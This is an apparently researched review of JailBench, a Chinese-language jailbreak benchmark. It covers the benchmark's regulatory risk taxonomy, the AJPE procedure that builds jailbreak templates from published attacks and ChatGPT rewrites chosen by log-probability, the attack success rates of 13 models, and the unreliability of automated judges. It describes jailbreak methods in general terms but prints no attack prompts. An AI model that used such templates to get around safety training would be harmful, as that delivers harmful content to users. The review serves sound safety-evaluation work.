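# JailBench: a Chinese-language benchmark of jailbreak resistance in large language models

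## What JailBench is and where its risk categories come from

JailBench is a Chinese-language test of how easily a user can trick a large language model (LLM) into giving harmful answers. Shuyi Liu, Simiao Cui, Haoran Bu, Yuming Shang and Xi Zhang built it at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Its 10,800 prompts combine 540 harmful questions with 20 reusable texts designed to keep a model from refusing. The team ran the test on 13 models and put the data on GitHub (Liu et al., 2025, *JailBench*).

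Liu and colleagues posted their paper online on 26 February 2025, with a note that the Pacific-Asia Conference on Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (PAKDD) had accepted it. The conference met in Sydney from 10 to 13 June 2025, and Springer published its proceedings in five volumes. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, give the paper's page numbers as 156 to 167. The paper is almost certainly in Part V of *Advances in Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining* (2025), number 15874 in Springer's series Lecture Notes in Computer Science. Srivastava and colleagues' link to Springer's site is broken, but its remaining digits match that volume's ISBN.

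### Refusals, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can give many models the same test. Every prompt in JailBench asks for something a model should not provide. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model gives the harmful content anyway. Often the harmful question stays the same and only the text around it changes. Surrounding text that works with any question is called a template.

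A question's wording does not determine whether a model has failed. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges the Judges?*, which presents a newer Chinese benchmark, that a model can safely refuse a plainly harmful question but give an unsafe reply to a disguised one. A judge therefore has to read each answer and decide whether the model failed. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or another LLM.

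The main measure in JailBench is the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = n / m

Here m is the number of prompts the model receives and n is the number it answers harmfully. If a model receives 200 prompts and answers 30 of them harmfully, its ASR is 30 / 200, or 15%. A lower ASR means a safer model. On the full set of 10,800 prompts, one percentage point equals 108 harmful answers.

ASR depends a good deal on the choices behind it. Researchers pick the prompts in the denominator, so an ASR of 15% does not mean that 15% of harmful requests succeed in daily use. The same model can also give different answers on different runs, so Srivastava and colleagues call ASR "session-specific" and suggest averaging over repeated runs. They also warn against comparing two applications by ASR alone when the prompts suit only one of them. They cite work by Eiras and others in which changes to the style of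 the answers, along with deliberate manipulation, increased by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that an automated judge missed on the same data. Judges also need rules for ambiguous cases. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of harmful text as unsafe because the harmful meaning still reaches the user.

### Why the authors wanted a harder test

Liu and colleagues saw three problems with the Chinese safety benchmarks available when they began. The benchmarks categorized risks inconsistently and incompletely, many relied on slow, costly manual writing, and their questions were too easy to refuse. The last problem shaped JailBench most. Models with ordinary safety training refuse blunt harmful requests almost every time, so testing them with such requests reveals little about where they are weak. Liu and colleagues report that one earlier collection of 100,000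 Chinese prompts drew harmful answers from ChatGPT only 1.63% of the time.

JailBench's own plain questions had the same problem. The 13 models had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 3.2% on the 540 questions alone and 59.0% with the templates attached. That gap is good evidence for the complaint that a model's refusal of a blunt question is a poor guide to how it will treat the same question in disguise. The older tests still have some use, since a model that fails even the blunt version has a more basic fault that any user could stumble on.

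### Five domains from a Chinese standard

Liu and colleagues worked with experts in security and linguistics to draw up a taxonomy of what counts as harmful, with five domains divided into 40 categories. The five domains follow the headings in the annex of a Chinese regulatory document almost exactly.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, released that document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), on 29 February 2024 under the number TC260-003. Liu and colleagues give the title as "Basic Security Requirements"; the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The document stems from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August, according to Geopolitechs'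 *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. Article 17 of the measures provides for a security assessment, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the TC260 document as the yardstick for that assessment.

The link in JailBench's footnote leads to a slightly later text, the draft national standard of 17 May 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2024). The draft builds on TC260-003 and keeps its taxonomy of 31 risks in five groups.

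The table lists those risks beside JailBench's domains. The question counts in the last column are inferred from the scores that Liu and colleagues report. The percentages for each domain vary in steps consistent with these counts, and weighting the domain scores by the counts reproduces the overall scores.

| JailBench domain | Risks that TC260 lists under the matching heading | Number of risks | Plain questions in JailBench (inferred) |
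|---|---|---|---|
| Violation of core socialist values | Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the image of the state; separatism and threats to unity or social stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits | 8 | 105 |
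| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 9 | 165 |
| Commercial offences and violations | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; other violations | 5 | 75 |
| Infringement of legal rights | Endangering someone's physical or mental health; using a likeness without permission; defaming reputation; defaming honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other infringements | 7 | 105 |
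| Specific security needs | Grossly inaccurate content; content that is not grossly wrong but cannot help the user | 2 | 90 |

JailBench thus has 40 risk categories, nine more than the standard's 31 risks. Liu and colleagues present the 40 in a diagram but do not explain in the text whether they split existing risks or added new ones. This matters most for the last domain, which TC260 wrote for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and automatic control. Both risks in that domain concern the quality of an answer, which may be wrong or useless, whereas a jailbreak test checks whether a model produces content it should have withheld. About a sixth of JailBench's questions are nevertheless in this domain, so Liu and colleagues must have read its heading more broadly than the two risks suggest.

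Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications is one of the organisations that drafted TC260-003, although none of JailBench's five authors is listed among the individual drafters. Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which together developed the five Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested, also helped draft it. These developers knew the list of risks long before it became a benchmark, which matters when interpreting their models' good results on the plain questions.

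### What the standard asks of providers

TC260 applies to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Before filing their service with the authorities, providers must assess it against the document and submit a report. If they do the assessment in-house, at least three responsible people must sign the report. Many of the duties concern training data. A provider may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that covers the 29 risks in the first four groups. The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to induce illegal content, and answer all others normally. If a user enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider must take measures such as suspending that user's service.

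TC260's rules for testing answers are the part closest to JailBench. TC260 tells providers to build a bank of test questions that covers all 31 risks, and recommends at least 2,000 questions with monthly updates. Providers then draw at least 1,000 of them at random and check the model's raw output by hand, by keyword and by classifier. Under each method, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, which limits the ASR to 10%. The average ASR was 3.2% on JailBench's plain questions, well below that limit, but 59.0% on the jailbreak prompts. Because TC260 does not tell providers to put jailbreak templates in the bank, the 59.0% doesn't prove that a model would fail the official assessment.

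A separate bank holds questions that the model should refuse. TC260 recommends at least 500 of these questions, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest JailBench for safety audits in the Chinese market because it follows this standard, but it has fewer questions than the standard recommends. Its 540 plain questions fall well short of the 2,000 that TC260 recommends for the general bank. JailBench also seems to fall short for the refusal bank, where 20 questions for each of 17 risks make 340, since it has only about 270 questions in the two domains concerned. Attaching 20 templates to every question creates more prompts but adds no new subject matter. The 540 questions came from a pool of more than 10,000, which would come much closer to meeting the recommendations.

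The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China have since published a full national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025. It was released on 25 April 2025, two months after JailBench, and took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and their five groups, so JailBench's domains still match the rules in force. The annex of risks was normative in TC260-003, meaning binding for anyone who follows the document, but the national standard labels it "for reference". This makes less practical difference than the label suggests, because the main text still requires 90% of a model's output to be free of the risks in that annex. The new standard also calls for test questions in every language a service supports, which a Chinese-only benchmark cannot supply.

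### Whose definition of harm

JailBench therefore counts an answer as "harmful" if it falls into one of its risk categories, which are based on Chinese regulation. Safety teams in other countries would recognise many of these categories. In introducing their translation of TC260's text, Georgetown University's editors describe algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as widely shared concerns, but they regard the guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history as specific to a tightly censored internet.

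The political entries fall in the first domain, which holds about a fifth of the questions. Under the headings on subversion and the image of the state, a sharp criticism of one-party rule could count as a successful attack. A developer elsewhere might find the same answer acceptable, and might even consider a refusal to be the fault. A low ASR therefore shows that a model avoids what this particular list prohibits, and is not a neutral measure of how much harm the model could do. Two models with the same overall ASR may also have failed on very different kinds of questions.

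Scores for each domain are only partly informative. The first domain groups terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography with subversion and separatism, so readers would need results for the individual categories to know whether a model helped an extremist or merely criticised a government.

JailBench also covers only part of what the Chinese rules require. It has no harmless questions, so a model that refused every prompt would get a perfect ASR of 0%. TC260 requires a further bank of at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and revolutionary martyrs, and a model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample. A chatbot that refused all political questions would fail that check, but JailBench's ASR cannot distinguish it from one that refuses only harmful questions.

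## How the questions and attack prompts were made

Liu and colleagues relied heavily on OpenAI's ChatGPT to sort questions and to write new questions and templates. ChatGPT was also one of the models they tested with the finished benchmark.

### Collecting the questions

The team started from four public datasets. Two contain English prompts. One of these comes from a project by Ganguli and others to provoke bad behaviour in language models, and the other from work by Zou and others on automated attacks. The other two datasets, SafetyBench and Flames, are earlier safety benchmarks with Chinese questions. The team translated any text that wasn't already in Chinese and corrected the result by hand, but does not say how many of the final questions are translations.

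A translated question tests whether a model's safety training carries over to Chinese. It is less useful for testing slang, allusion or wordplay, even though the complexity of Chinese expression was one of the team's reasons for wanting a Chinese benchmark. SafetyBench's 11,435 items are multiple-choice, as Srivastava and colleagues note, whereas JailBench needs questions that a model answers in free text. The team presumably rewrote the items it took from SafetyBench, but does not describe that step.

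Some of the questions came with category labels, and Liu and colleagues mapped these to their own 40 categories. ChatGPT labelled the rest. The team then checked a random sample by hand but did not report its size or how many errors they found. Wrong labels would distort the scores for each domain but would not change a model's overall ASR.

Several categories still had few questions. The team attributes this to the particular character of Chinese language and culture, so the gaps were probably widest in the categories most specific to China. Writing the missing questions by hand would have been too expensive, so the team gave ChatGPT a target category and a few randomly chosen examples from the existing data, and had it write more. Several rounds of this brought the question pool to more than 10,000. ChatGPT, an American company's model, may therefore have written most of the distinctively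 Chinese questions by imitating a few examples. Its safety training may also have kept it from writing the most extreme questions.

A pool can grow this way without becoming much more varied. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) told three leading models to write test texts that varied in topic, length and style. Each model's texts still resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. The experiments used languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and Xu and colleagues consider the effect minimal in well-resourced languages. Chinese is well-resourced, so the problem is probably mild here, but Liu and colleagues report no measure of diversity that could confirm this.

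Another risk is that some "harmful" questions are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this problem in an English set of 160 prompts, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Models "failed" on 31% to 52% of the set without a jailbreak. The average failure rate on JailBench's plain questions was 3.2%, so JailBench is unlikely to have this problem to the same extent.

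### Two sets with one name

Liu and colleagues use "JailBench Seed" for two different things. They give that name to the whole pool of more than 10,000 questions when describing the data collection, but the "JailBench Seed" scores in their results table are consistent with a set of 540 questions. Srivastava and colleagues also describe the seed file as 540 base prompts. Three separate names are clearer: the question pool (more than 10,000 questions), the seed set (the 540 questions taken from it) and the jailbreak set (the 10,800 prompts built on the seed set).

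The team does not explain how it chose the 540 questions. They can't be divided equally among the 40 categories, since each would get 13.5. But the question counts inferred for the five domains are all multiples of 15, which looks more like a quota than a random draw.

### How AJPE produces templates

Liu and colleagues made the templates with a procedure they call the Automatic Jailbreak Prompt Engineer (AJPE). It starts from published attacks because effective templates are scarce and slow to write by hand.

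| Stage | Input | Output | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Templates from five research papers on jailbreaks | Chinese versions, refined by hand | None given |
| Testing | Randomly chosen templates joined to questions from the pool | Answers from a group of models, sorted by a judge into harmful and harmless | Drop templates whose ASR is below a preset threshold (value not given) |
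| Writing | Surviving templates, with the harmful questions and answers they produced | New templates by ChatGPT | None given |
| Scoring | The new templates | A larger template pool, eventually over 1,000 | Keep those with the highest log-probability scores (cut-off not given) |
| Final choice | The template pool | 20 templates | Keep the "most effective" (measure not given) |

Combining each of the 20 templates with each of the 540 questions gives 10,800 prompts. The template pool also includes the published templates that passed the test, so the final 20 may contain some of these as well as ChatGPT's. The team does not report how many came from each source.

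The scoring stage comes from research on writing ordinary prompts. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) wanted to automate the search for good instructions. They showed a model pairs of inputs and correct outputs, asked it what instruction would connect them, and scored its suggestions. AJPE applies the idea to pairs of harmful questions and answers, with a template as the instruction to be found.

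One of the scores Zhou and colleagues tried was log probability. A language model writes text piece by piece, and each possible next piece has a probability. Suppose the three words of the wanted answer have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 after one prompt. The whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3. If a second prompt raises the three probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.648 and its logarithm is about −0.43. The second prompt scores better because a logarithm closer to zero means the wanted answer is more likely.

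Most of AJPE's new templates presumably fail, and a count of successes cannot rank the failures. Zhou and colleagues expected log probability to help in this situation by giving a finer signal among poor candidates. It also removes the need for a judge to read every answer.

But when they compared the two kinds of score on 24 tasks, with 250 instructions for each, the plain share of correct answers tracked test performance better, so they made it their default. The counterpart in a jailbreak test would be the ASR, so Liu and colleagues adopted the score that had done worse in the work they cite. They offer no comparison showing that it works better on templates.

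It is also unclear which text Liu and colleagues scored. They refer to the log probability of "model outputs" and to the model's confidence in the text it generates, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the probability of a desired answer fixed in advance. If Liu and colleagues scored whatever the model wrote, a short and confident refusal would rate very highly. The 2023 survey *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* describes a further variant that scores the probability of the prompt itself and so favours ordinary-sounding wording. Without knowing which version the team used, readers cannot tell how closely the score corresponds to harmfulness.

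### AJPE against five older methods

Liu and colleagues compared AJPE with five published attack methods: AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, DeepInception, Jailbroken and In-Context Attack. They conclude that AJPE has the highest average ASR, at 69.1%, followed by Jailbroken at 61.2%. The ranking is right, but the reported averages for the older methods contain errors. Averaging the 13 printed scores for each method gives 69.0% for AJPE and 65.4% for Jailbroken, which cuts the lead from about eight points to about four.

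The table gives averages recomputed from the scores for each model. Attack efficiency (AE), a second measure that discounts long prompts, is as printed.

| Method | Mean ASR, all 13 models | Mean ASR, 5 Chinese models | Mean ASR, other 8 models | Mean AE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJPE | 69.0% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 0.7 |
| Jailbroken | 65.4% | 89.6% | 50.2% | 0.1 |
| AutoDAN | 62.5% | 85.3% | 48.3% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
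| GPTFuzzer | 44.7% | 54.9% | 38.3% | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| In-Context Attack | 13.5% | 9.2% | 16.1% | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| DeepInception | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.5 |

AJPE has the highest ASR on only five of the 13 models, which are GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Meta's three Llama models. It averages 67.0% on those five, compared with 22.5% for Jailbroken. On the other eight, which include all five Chinese models, Jailbroken averages 92.1% and AJPE 70.3%.

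AJPE's main achievement is that it works on models that resist the older attacks. OpenAI and Meta may have trained their models against well-known templates, in which case new wording would help, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this. On the Chinese models, the older attacks were more effective than AJPE. This is awkward for a method meant to strengthen a Chinese benchmark, especially since four of the five rival attacks (all but In-Context Attack) come from papers that supplied AJPE's starting templates. ChatGPT's imitations of those templates did worse on the Chinese models than the strongest originals.

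Liu and colleagues do not give the number of prompts tested, but every score is consistent with a test of 300 prompts, or 100 for In-Context Attack. With 300 independent prompts, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points either way. The lead on GPT-4, 38.7% against 31.0%, is therefore narrow, while the leads on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the Llama models are much too large to be due to chance.

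The team also does not say whether the older methods ran in Chinese, or whether every method had the same number of tries. The number of tries greatly affects the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, where the first had 392 tries at each question and the second had one. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

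The AJPE results also do not carry over directly to the finished benchmark. AJPE reached 88.0% on GPT-3.5-Turbo in this comparison, but the jailbreak set reached 73.9%. The two tests must have used different prompts.

### Attack efficiency

Liu and colleagues introduced AE because a long template may contain a lot of useless text. Their formula is:

AE = k × (1/m) × Σ e^(−lₛ/lₒ)

The sum includes only the successful prompts. For each one, lₛ is the length of the full jailbreak prompt and lₒ is the length of the original question. As in the ASR, m is the number of prompts tried. The scaling factor k is the same for every method, so it does not affect their ranking.

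If every successful prompt counted as 1, the formula would simply give k times the ASR. Instead a success counts for less as the prompt gets longer, and the discount is exponential:

| Length of jailbreak prompt relative to question | Weight of one success, before k |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.050 |
| 10 times | 0.000045 |
| 30 times | 0.00000000000009 |

A successful prompt 3 times the question's length counts as much as about 1,100 successful prompts 10 times its length, and one at 10 times counts as much as nearly 500 million at 30 times. A method that always works with prompts 10 times the question's length would therefore tie with one that works once in 1,100 attempts with prompts 3 times its length. This is a strange way to measure efficiency, because an attacker who pastes in a template hardly cares whether it is one paragraph or three.

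DeepInception succeeds about one time in 20, yet its AE is five times that of Jailbroken, which succeeds about two times in three. DeepInception's AE per successful prompt is also roughly ten times AJPE's, so AJPE's first place comes from its much higher ASR, not from having the shortest prompts.

AE also depends on the question's length. With a 300-character template, the full prompt is 11 times as long as a 30-character question, but only 4 times as long as a 100-character one. If the template is equally successful with both, its AE is about 1,100 times as high on the longer question. Comparing methods by AE is therefore fair only if they were all tested on the same questions.

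Liu and colleagues do not state k. It must be at least about 30, since a jailbreak prompt cannot be shorter than the question it contains and DeepInception has an AE of 1.0 on one model with an ASR of 8.3%. Anyone adding a new method to the table would need the exact value. The ASR is the better guide for judging models.

### What selection does to the scores

Liu and colleagues kept only 20 of more than 1,000 templates, citing the size of the dataset and the computation required. Combining every template with every question would have produced over ten million prompts for each model. But they kept the 20 most effective templates, which raises the ASR by design.

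*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much the choice of prompts can affect a benchmark's results. It built several English-language benchmarks of 500 prompts each from one pool of attacks. The average attack success rate was 53.1% when the prompts were drawn at random and 81.8% when they were the ones that had worked on the most models in a trial. But the stronger benchmark told models apart less well, separating 32 of 45 pairs with confidence, compared with 39 for the random one. Scores bunch together when nearly every prompt works on nearly every model.

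Strong attacks are a reasonable choice for a stress test. However, JailBench's average of 59.0% comes from hand-picked templates, so it is only weak evidence of how models respond to a typical jailbreak. Running 20 randomly drawn templates alongside the chosen 20 would have shown how much of the figure comes from selection, but it would also have doubled the number of prompts.

The JailBench paper does not name the models on which the team tried out the templates. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the model, questions and judge used to develop an attack from those used to measure it, and the JailBench paper does not make clear whether the team did this for any of the three. If the trials included some of the 13 tested models, the team chose templates partly for their success against those models, but not against the rest.

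The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 older language models in turn to filter the easy items out of four test sets. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filter, and the ranking of the rest changed with the choice of filter. Zhang and colleagues found less evidence of a problem with jailbreaks. They named their four trial models and tested the finished benchmark on 13 others. Ten of the 13 had a higher ASR than the average of the four, so the trial models did not stand out as the weakest. However, one of the four, Llama2-7B, is unusually cautious and probably pulled their average down. When the team removed a whole model family from the trial group, the ASR of other models in that family changed by at most 1.6 points.

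The team may also have tried out templates on some of the 540 questions, since it drew both sets from the same pool. Zhou and colleagues avoided this overlap in one experiment by using 100 questions to choose instructions and testing them on the other 717.

ChatGPT's double role is the most visible overlap, because the paper's headline result is the 73.9% ASR against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo). Models usually do better on tests they wrote themselves, as *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found for seven models in mathematics and language understanding. Doing better on a safety test means a lower ASR, so this bias could make ChatGPT look safer than it is. The bias is probably small here, because Yuan and colleagues traced 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answers in the model's own answer key, and JailBench has no answer key.

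If ChatGPT was in the trial group, selection would have the opposite effect and may have inflated AJPE's score on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was 88.0%, more than twice the next method's 39.3%. But AJPE also has wide leads on the Llama models, which wrote none of the templates, so ChatGPT's role in writing them isn't needed to explain the result.

The 10,800 prompts also provide less evidence than 10,800 independent prompts would, because they share 20 templates. Each template accounts for 540 prompts, or 5% of the total. If one template always worked against a model, a developer could lower the model's ASR by five percentage points by training it to recognise that template, without making it any safer against other attacks.

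## What the tests on 13 models found

Liu and colleagues ran the seed set and the jailbreak set on 13 models that can write Chinese. Developers released all 13 in 2023 and 2024, so the scores are for older models. In the names, "7B" means 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The counts in the third column are the printed seed percentages multiplied by 540.

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to the 540 seed questions | ASR, seed set | ASR, jailbreak set |
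|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 1 | 0.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Meta | 7 | 1.3% | 43.9% |
| Llama2-7B | Meta | 8 | 1.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | 2 | 0.4% | 49.7% |
| InternLM2-7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 0 | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama2-13B | Meta | 3 | 0.6% | 55.4% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Zhipu AI | 8 | 1.5% | 58.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | LMSYS (university researchers) | 46 | 8.5% | 59.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS | 28 | 5.2% | 66.3% |
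| Qwen1.5-7B | Alibaba | 4 | 0.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI | 42 | 7.8% | 73.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu AI | 11 | 2.0% | 75.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral AI | 64 | 11.9% | 78.1% |
| Mean | | 17 | 3.2% | 59.0% |

The jailbreak templates made every model far less safe. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to one of the plain questions and to about 3,700 of the 10,800 jailbreak prompts.

A model's score on the plain questions only roughly predicts its score under jailbreak. Qwen1.5-7B gave harmful answers to four plain questions and Vicuna-7B to 46, yet Qwen1.5-7B did worse once the jailbreak templates were attached. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.7, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

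The templates also reduced the relative differences between domains. On plain questions, core socialist values had the highest average ASR of the five domains, at 5.8%, and discrimination had 1.5%. With the templates, discrimination rose to 61.1%, half a point below the highest domain, and core socialist values rose to 56.0%, the second lowest.

### Chinese models and the others

Liu and colleagues conclude that the Chinese models are safer than the international ones, particularly on core socialist values. They cite average ASRs of 0.93% for the Chinese models and 4.61% for the international ones. These figures are correct but cover only the plain questions. The averages below, recalculated from the published scores, include the jailbreak set.

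| Models | All domains, seed set | All domains, jailbreak set | Core socialist values, seed set | Core socialist values, jailbreak set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Chinese models | 0.9% | 61.3% | 1.1% | 58.4% |
| 8 other models | 4.6% | 57.5% | 8.7% | 54.6% |
| 7 others, without GPT-4 | 5.2% | 60.8% | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 and the 3 Llama models | 0.9% | 45.6% | 1.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral and the 2 Vicuna models | 8.3% | 69.4% | 15.7% | 74.2% |

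The Chinese models lose their advantage under jailbreak. Their average is almost four points worse than the other eight models' average, though the two are level if GPT-4 is left out. Neither comparison is strong evidence about Chinese models in general, since the five tested range from 49.7% to 75.0%.

Even on plain questions, the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models comes from half of the non-Chinese ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral and the two Vicuna models gave 180 of the 199 harmful answers from non-Chinese models. GPT-4 and the Llama models did as well as the Chinese models. This grouping is based on the scores themselves, so it isn't an independent test, but it does show that a non-Chinese model can refuse these questions reliably.

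Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers applied stricter safety controls when training on Chinese text. This is plausible for the political questions, especially since three of the developers helped draft the standard on which those questions are based. But the training evidently did not protect the models well against the jailbreak templates. On core socialist values, the Chinese models failed 58.4% of the time under jailbreak, compared with 35.0% for GPT-4 and the Llama models.

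Weak Chinese may explain part of the Llama models' lead. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on English, and a model that cannot follow a long Chinese prompt will give fewer harmful answers even if its safety training is poor. The results also depend on the attack, since the older Jailbroken method worked far better on the Chinese models than on the others, while AJPE worked less well on them.

### Larger models, newer models and the weakest model

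Liu and colleagues also report that larger models are generally more vulnerable to jailbreaks than smaller ones in the same family, but only two pairs allow a clean comparison. Vicuna-13B's attack success rate is 7.0 points higher than Vicuna-7B's, and Llama2-13B's is 6.7 points higher than Llama2-7B's. Each template accounts for five points of a model's score, so two templates that worked on the larger model and failed on the smaller one could produce either gap. On plain questions, the larger model was safer in both pairs.

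JailBench also compares attack methods on two pairs of larger and smaller models. With AJPE, the larger model was again more vulnerable in both pairs. With the five older methods, the larger model had the higher attack success rate in five of the ten comparisons and the lower rate in the other five. AutoDAN, for example, succeeded on 20.0% of prompts with Llama2-13B and 48.3% with Llama2-7B. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on the attack.

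*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which re-tested 11 English jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, suggests why larger models might sometimes be less resistant. It observed that smaller models can have a lower ASR because they fail to follow complicated jailbreak instructions and drift off the subject. Such a low ASR reflects a lack of ability, so it could rise if a developer improved the model's general skills.

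The claim that newer models are "consistently" safer is too strong. Qwen2-7B improved on Qwen1.5-7B by 21.9 points, and GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Llama3-8B scored better overall than both Llama 2 models, but it did worse than Llama2-7B on discrimination and on specific security needs. GLM-4-9B was 16.2 points worse overall than its predecessor, ChatGLM3-6B, and worse in all five domains. GLM-4-9B is also larger, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of size from that of age.

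Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found that ASR was generally lower for newer Llama and GPT models. This broad trend is probably real, but a new release can be less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, as GLM-4-9B was.

Liu and colleagues state that GPT-4 is the safest model overall and that Mistral-7B has the highest ASR in every domain. GPT-4 does have the lowest overall ASR on the jailbreak set, though Llama3-8B beat it there in two domains and InternLM2-7B beat it by one question on the seed set. Mistral has the highest overall ASR on both sets, but not in every domain. In discrimination, it scored 76.5% under jailbreak, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GLM-4-9B both scored 76.6%, a difference of only about three prompts. The exception is clearer on plain discrimination questions, where Mistral gave four harmful answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo gave nine.

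### The unnamed judge

All these scores depend on a judge that Liu and colleagues do not identify. They mention "security evaluators" when they describe testing the templates, but they do not give the judge's instructions or its rate of agreement with human raters. The 13 models produced 147,420 answers across the two sets, so the team very likely used an automated judge for most of them.

The choice of judge can greatly change an ASR. Huang, Zhang and colleagues collected 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave to English jailbreak prompts, leaving out those with obvious refusal phrases. Human labellers counted an answer as a success if it reflected an understanding of the harmful request and answered it completely, and they found 73 successes (22%). The team then had eight existing automated judges and their own, JailMeter, assess the same answers.

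They report each judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that were true successes) and recall (the share of true successes that it flagged). The ASR that the judge would have given can be calculated from these two figures. For example, JailbreakRadar had a recall of 98.6%, so it flagged 72 of the 73 successes. Its precision was 23.6%, so it must have flagged about 305 answers in all, or 92% of the total. The table repeats this calculation for a selection of judges, most of which are named after the attack or benchmark that introduced them.

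| Judge | Accuracy against human labels | ASR the judge would report (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | 22% |
| I-FSJ | 77.9% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | about 8% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 22% |
| HarmBench, prompted version | 79.7% | 34% |
| PastTense | 69.4% | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 92% |

Accuracy alone is a poor way to choose a judge. I-FSJ flagged nothing and was still 77.9% accurate, because most of the jailbreak attempts failed. StrongREJECT and HarmBench are almost equally accurate, yet using one would give an attack success rate (ASR) about four times as high as using the other.

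These gaps are probably wider than they would be on a full benchmark, since the dataset leaves out the easy refusals on which most judges agree. They also depend on the model that applies the judge's rules. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on the same 330 answers, using a different model behind five of them. StrongREJECT's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 93.0%. The best judge, JADES, reached 95.2% and wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failed attacks. Automated judges can therefore be accurate, at least in English, but readers need to know both the judge's rules and the model that applied them.

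Judges did worse in a larger test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human-labelled answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. One judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. The test was unusually hard, because it excluded every answer the first judge had considered safe, and one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts at a question. It is good evidence that judges can fail badly on borderline answers, but weaker evidence about their accuracy on a whole benchmark.

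Part of the disagreement is about what should count as harm. A model may accept a harmful request and then write something vague or useless. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a checklist for each of its 200 questions of what a useful answer must contain. Some of the attacks it tested had ASRs above 90% in earlier reports, but the best averaged only about 30% under the checklists. These figures aren't directly comparable, because an answer that covers half of a checklist earns half a point. The checklists did make judging more consistent. Three models used as judges agreed with two human experts on 89% to 97% of a sample of 700 answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 93%. If JailBench's judge counted any willing answer as harmful, its 59.0% would overstate how much useful help the models gave.

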